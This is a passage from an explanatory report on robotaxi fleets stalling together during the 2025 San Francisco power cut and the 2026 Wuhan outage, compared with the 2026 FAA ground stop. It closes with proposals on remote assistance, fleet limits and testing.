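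According to the city, some of those stops delayed emergency crews and public transport. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car was in its way. Waymo cars also obstructed firefighters at the burning substation and at another fire. One bus or tram was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took more than two and a half hours in total, most of it on hold.

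SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut using its records, and it believes that busy staff left many incidents unreported. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. Waymo had stopped offering rides by then, but that did not clear the cars already on the street.

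The accounts differ in places. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while SFMTA found at least four incidents in which emergency workers had moved one or more cars. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits Waymo's filing, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, but Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests, not to lost connections.

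Waymo has since changed its software so that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals alerts its staff, who can mark an area as blacked out. With this information, the cars send fewer confirmation requests. This should shorten the queue, but it relies on staff marking the right area and on the message reaching the cars.

In May 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it protected riders during major disruptions. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, approved Waymo's updated safety plan and its expansion into more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the December power cut and the danger of cars blocking its trolley tracks. Commission staff ruled the objection out of scope because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees the cars' safety on the road. The disposition contains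 no finding on the power cut.

### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

Late on 31 March 2026, many driverless taxis stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, China, and could not move. They belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu. Police blamed a "system failure", and a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Police also said that all passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt (Cheng, 2026, *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan*). However, CarExpert's *China suspends robotaxi permits after mass outage* cites another outlet's report of at least three road accidents linked to the stoppage.

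"System failure" explains little. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car mentioned a "network issue" about half an hour into the stoppage. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the more likely cause. Analysts cited by TechNode suggested that a communication or software fault might have triggered a "safe stop" function designed without enough thought for what would happen if many cars used it at once. These explanations are unofficial, and investigators had not confirmed a cause by the end of April.

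Chinese authorities responded before the cause was clear. On 29 April, *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) reported that they had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles, which prevented companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new trials or expanding into new cities. Baidu's operations in Wuhan were also suspended during the investigation. CarExpert adds that the industry ministry called for broader safety reviews and tighter oversight. These measures limit fleet growth but do not set a technical standard for how a fleet should behave when it loses its network connection.

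### Why one car's risk does not scale to a fleet

In San Francisco, the traffic lights went out, and many cars then needed the same remote workers at the same time. If the suspicions about Wuhan are right, the cars there lost a shared network. In both cases, something outside the vehicles would have affected many of them at once, no matter how well their own sensors worked.

A developer who tests cars one at a time can badly underestimate this risk. Suppose a city has 1,000 cars, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of stopping in a traffic lane on any day. If the stops are independent, the city can expect one a day, and ten or more on the same day about once in 25,000 years. But Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 case in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in one San Francisco neighbourhood, and much larger stoppages followed in 2025 and 2026. As with redundant sensors, a calculation that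 assumes independence is almost irrelevant when a single cause can stop many cars.

The harm also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Suppose an ambulance can take either of two streets, and each has a 1% chance of being blocked by a stopped car. Both are blocked once in 10,000 trips. If a network failure stops enough cars to raise each street's chance to 30%, both are blocked on 9% of trips, or 900 times as often.

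Remote help can fail just as abruptly. Suppose that 20 assistants take 30 seconds to answer each request, so they can handle 40 a minute. During a power cut, each car drives for an average of 15 minutes before it needs an answer. With 400 cars, the assistants receive about 26 requests a minute and keep up, and about 13 cars are stopped at any moment waiting for an answer. With 800 cars, the assistants cannot keep up, so each car waits about five minutes and about 200 are stopped at any moment. Doubling the fleet increases the number of stopped cars about fifteenfold, which a test with one car, or even 400, would not have revealed.

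Asking for confirmation can therefore make sense for one uncertain car but be a poor policy for the fleet. Waymo says it introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

### Aircraft held on the ground

Air traffic controllers can stop thousands of aircraft at once with much less danger if the aircraft have not yet taken off. On 13 November 2026, communications failed at the US centres that guide aircraft between airports. The FAA halted all departures at 3:54 p.m. Eastern time, 18 minutes after the failure began, and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. Its notice, quoted in The Watchers' *FAA grounds all departing flights across the US after communications outage* (2026), ordered departing traffic to stay on the ground "for reasons of safety".

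According to Chicago Crusader's *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown* (2026), the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, said that evening that the FAA had shut the system down because overloaded routers had begun to send inconsistent data. He added that officials were still working out the details. The agency chose to go without data rather than risk a controller believing faulty data.

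When the order came, more than 3,000 flights to US airports were already in the air. The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026) reports that these aircraft were allowed to continue, though hundreds of flights had to divert. Airliners carry their own navigation equipment and reserve fuel, so they can keep flying for a while after a failure on the ground. Keeping other aircraft on the ground also left controllers with fewer to manage. The FAA said that every flight was accounted for (Rose, Kim and Chappell, 2026, *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*).

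The halt was still disruptive. News outlets' counts of cancelled flights range from about 4,000 in the early evening to roughly 10,000 by the end of the day. Parked aircraft also take up space, and passengers who had landed in Los Angeles and Austin had to stay on board because their aircraft could not reach a gate. If the halt had lasted much longer, a shortage of parking could have begun to affect arriving flights.

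Robotaxi companies can copy part of this approach by keeping cars in their depots when a shared input fails. Waymo began recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. on the day of the power cut because its own buildings had lost power, but it kept offering rides for almost three more hours. Cars already on the road, like the 3,000 flights in the air, need a way to reach a suitable place to stop.

### Making a stop less dangerous

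Many critics want cars to leave the traffic lane before they stop. This usually lowers the risk on a motorway, as in the example above, and keeps a city street open. But pulling over automatically after an impact can be dangerous, as the Cruise collision showed. Cars can also pull over in a bad place. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several automated vehicles pulled over and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Kröger and Brettin add that a hard shoulder may not have room for a whole fleet. A company could reserve a separate parking place for each car in advance, but the cars would need to store these assignments on board in case the network failed.

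SFMTA asks regulators to require joint exercises with local agencies and emergency plans that match the size of the fleet. Regulators could go further and limit how many cars may operate in one area. In the example of the 20 assistants, a limit of about 600 cars would prevent a lasting backlog. The company could instead hire more assistants, but they would have little to do on ordinary days. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University also sees a need to regulate remote assistance.

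Limiting how many cars may stop at once would be dangerous if it forced a car with a failed sensor to keep driving. It is safer to limit beforehand how many cars are on the road. Companies could also release new software to a small part of the fleet first, so that one faulty update could not stop every car.

Engineers can reduce the need for both measures by building cars that can finish a trip, or at least park, without a network. A car with working cameras, lidar and a stored map may be able to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking anyone. The drawback is that nobody checks the car's decision. Suppose unaided cars make a dangerous mistake at one dark signal in 10,000, and confirmation reduces this to one in 100,000. Over 7,000 crossings, confirmation would prevent an average of about 0.6 dangerous mistakes. Whether that justifies the stalled cars depends on how many ambulances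 and fire engines they delay, and for how long.

Tandon and colleagues propose making it easier for people at the scene to direct a stopped car. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and may end up moving the car themselves. A car that reliably followed their gestures would save time, but it would also need to recognize who had the authority to direct it. City officials and Waymo agree that emergency workers spend too much effort moving disabled cars.

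### Comparing the options

Some of the information needed to judge these proposals exists, but companies keep much of it confidential. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator. SFMTA has asked the commission to make the number, length and location of such stops public. Researchers would also need to know the cause of each stop, whether the car was in a traffic lane, what it blocked and how it left.

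Waymo's 7,000 crossings are weak evidence of how safely cars could manage alone. Even if none involved a dangerous mistake, the 95% confidence upper limit on the rate of such mistakes would be about one in 2,300 crossings. Some of the cars also had help from a remote worker. Researchers should analyze the unaided crossings separately and count near misses as well as crashes, since crashes are too rare to compare.

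Researchers could simulate the evening of the power cut using the positions of the 829 cars and the city's dispatch records. They could compare the crashes and emergency delays that result when the cars wait for confirmation, proceed without it, pull over, or return to their depots at noon. Regulators would have to decide beforehand how many minutes of ambulance delay count as much as one crash, because a company could otherwise choose the weighting that favours its own design.

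The simulation would need checking against real cars. On closed streets, a company could cut the network connection to 20 cars without warning, then to 40 and 80, and measure how many reach a parking place and how long the rest block a lane. The test should include an emergency vehicle trying to get through and, because of the Cruise accident, a dummy under one of the cars.
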